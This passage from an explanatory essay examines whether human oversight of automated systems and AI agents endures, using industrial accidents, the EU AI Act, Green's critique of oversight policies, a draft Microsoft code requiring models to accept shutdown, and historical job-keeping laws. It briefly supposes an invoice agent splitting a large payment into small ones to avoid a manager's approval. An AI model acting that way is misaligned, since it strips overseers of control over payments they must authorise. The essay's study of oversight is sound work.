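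One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and that poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those mistakes. The operators had the authority to keep the water running but lacked the information to use that authority well.

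Blame can also fall on someone who really was careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

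The AI Act could put more employees in this position. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. McClune's opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but workplaces penalise that person. An employee looks slow for stopping too many payments and negligent for missing a bad one.

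A firm may even want a reviewer who checks nothing. Suppose the invoice company's clerk approves everything without looking but still costs $4,000 a month in wages and delays. If a human signature lowers the company's expected legal costs by $5,000 a month, the company gains $1,000 a month from keeping a clerk who catches no errors. In this case the objection is right that the person stays, but people have lost oversight anyway.

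Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper. He compared 41 policies that called for human oversight with research on how people actually use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can answer critics of a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and so adopt a system it should have rejected. If the system then harms someone, both the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

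Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this evidence. This requirement is harder to meet with a signature alone, because the agency would have to test its reviewers, perhaps with planted errors.

His evidence comes mostly from tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants, which were often bad enough that rejecting them was a sensible option. A government that rejected an AI more accurate than its officials would lose that extra accuracy. But the false sense of security could be just as strong, because when an AI is very accurate, people have little reason to ask whether the official would notice a rare failure.

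### An AI that gives way to people

A company can try to build an AI that obeys people when they step in, instead of adding a person to the process. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft should guide models from 2027 onwards, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task if it can only succeed by getting around the rules.

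Suppose an agent at the invoice company needs a manager's approval for a large payment, and the manager is on holiday. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should leave the invoice unpaid rather than split it into small payments that need no approval. This would annoy some customers, but a company liable for the payments might prefer it.

The code could preserve people's ability to correct AI even if they no longer have jobs in the process, which would count against the third premise. But an AI's acceptance of every order to stop helps only if someone knows when to give the order. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably a model would follow it. Because the code is Microsoft's own, it does not bind competitors.

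### Whether the rules last

A law that requires human checks binds every firm in the country, but competition between states can still weaken it. According to Gizmodo, Doctronic was discussing an expansion to Texas, Arizona and Missouri soon after its Utah pilot began. Texas, Arizona and Delaware already have schemes for waiving rules, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let AI developers avoid some federal rules for up to ten years (Hooper Lundy). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies use Article 22's contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

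States still have some power, because a company that treats patients in Utah has to follow Utah's rules, wherever its servers are. Federal law also sets limits that states can't remove. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's AI might count as a medical device, which could mean it needs federal permission. States can probably keep rules about local services more easily than rules about software or research, which a company can move abroad.

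Some laws have kept human workers in place for decades. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, and Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. Pump attendants do little that drivers couldn't do themselves, but they cost each driver little, and few people will cross a state line to avoid them. A legal requirement for a human worker can therefore outlast any technical need by decades if the cost is small and rivals can't escape the rule.

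American railway firemen were less secure. They had shovelled coal on steam engines, and a 1937 agreement between unions and railways kept them on most diesel engines, which burn no coal. By the 1950s the railways were losing business to trucking companies, which didn't have to pay firemen. In 1963 an arbitration board created by Congress found that about 90 percent of the firemen on freight and yard engines were unnecessary. The agreement did not save the jobs, though they took many more years to disappear.

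Large airliners were once required to carry a flight engineer, who watched the engines and fuel. After automation took over most of this work, a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without one. Flight engineers then disappeared as airlines replaced their older planes. American rules still require two pilots on every airliner, although automation does much of the flying. The second pilot is useful in an emergency and doesn't slow the plane down.

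A British law of 1865 required a person who did slow the machine down. Someone had to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every steam vehicle on the road, carrying a red flag. This made little difference while the vehicles were hardly faster than a walker, but it would have made a motor car pointless. Parliament abolished the requirement for light vehicles in 1896, when the car industry was just beginning. A rule that a person must approve each action of an AI agent would slow the agent down in the same way. A rule that two people must approve the release of a new AI model is closer to requiring a second pilot, because it adds little delay, at least while a model takes months to build.
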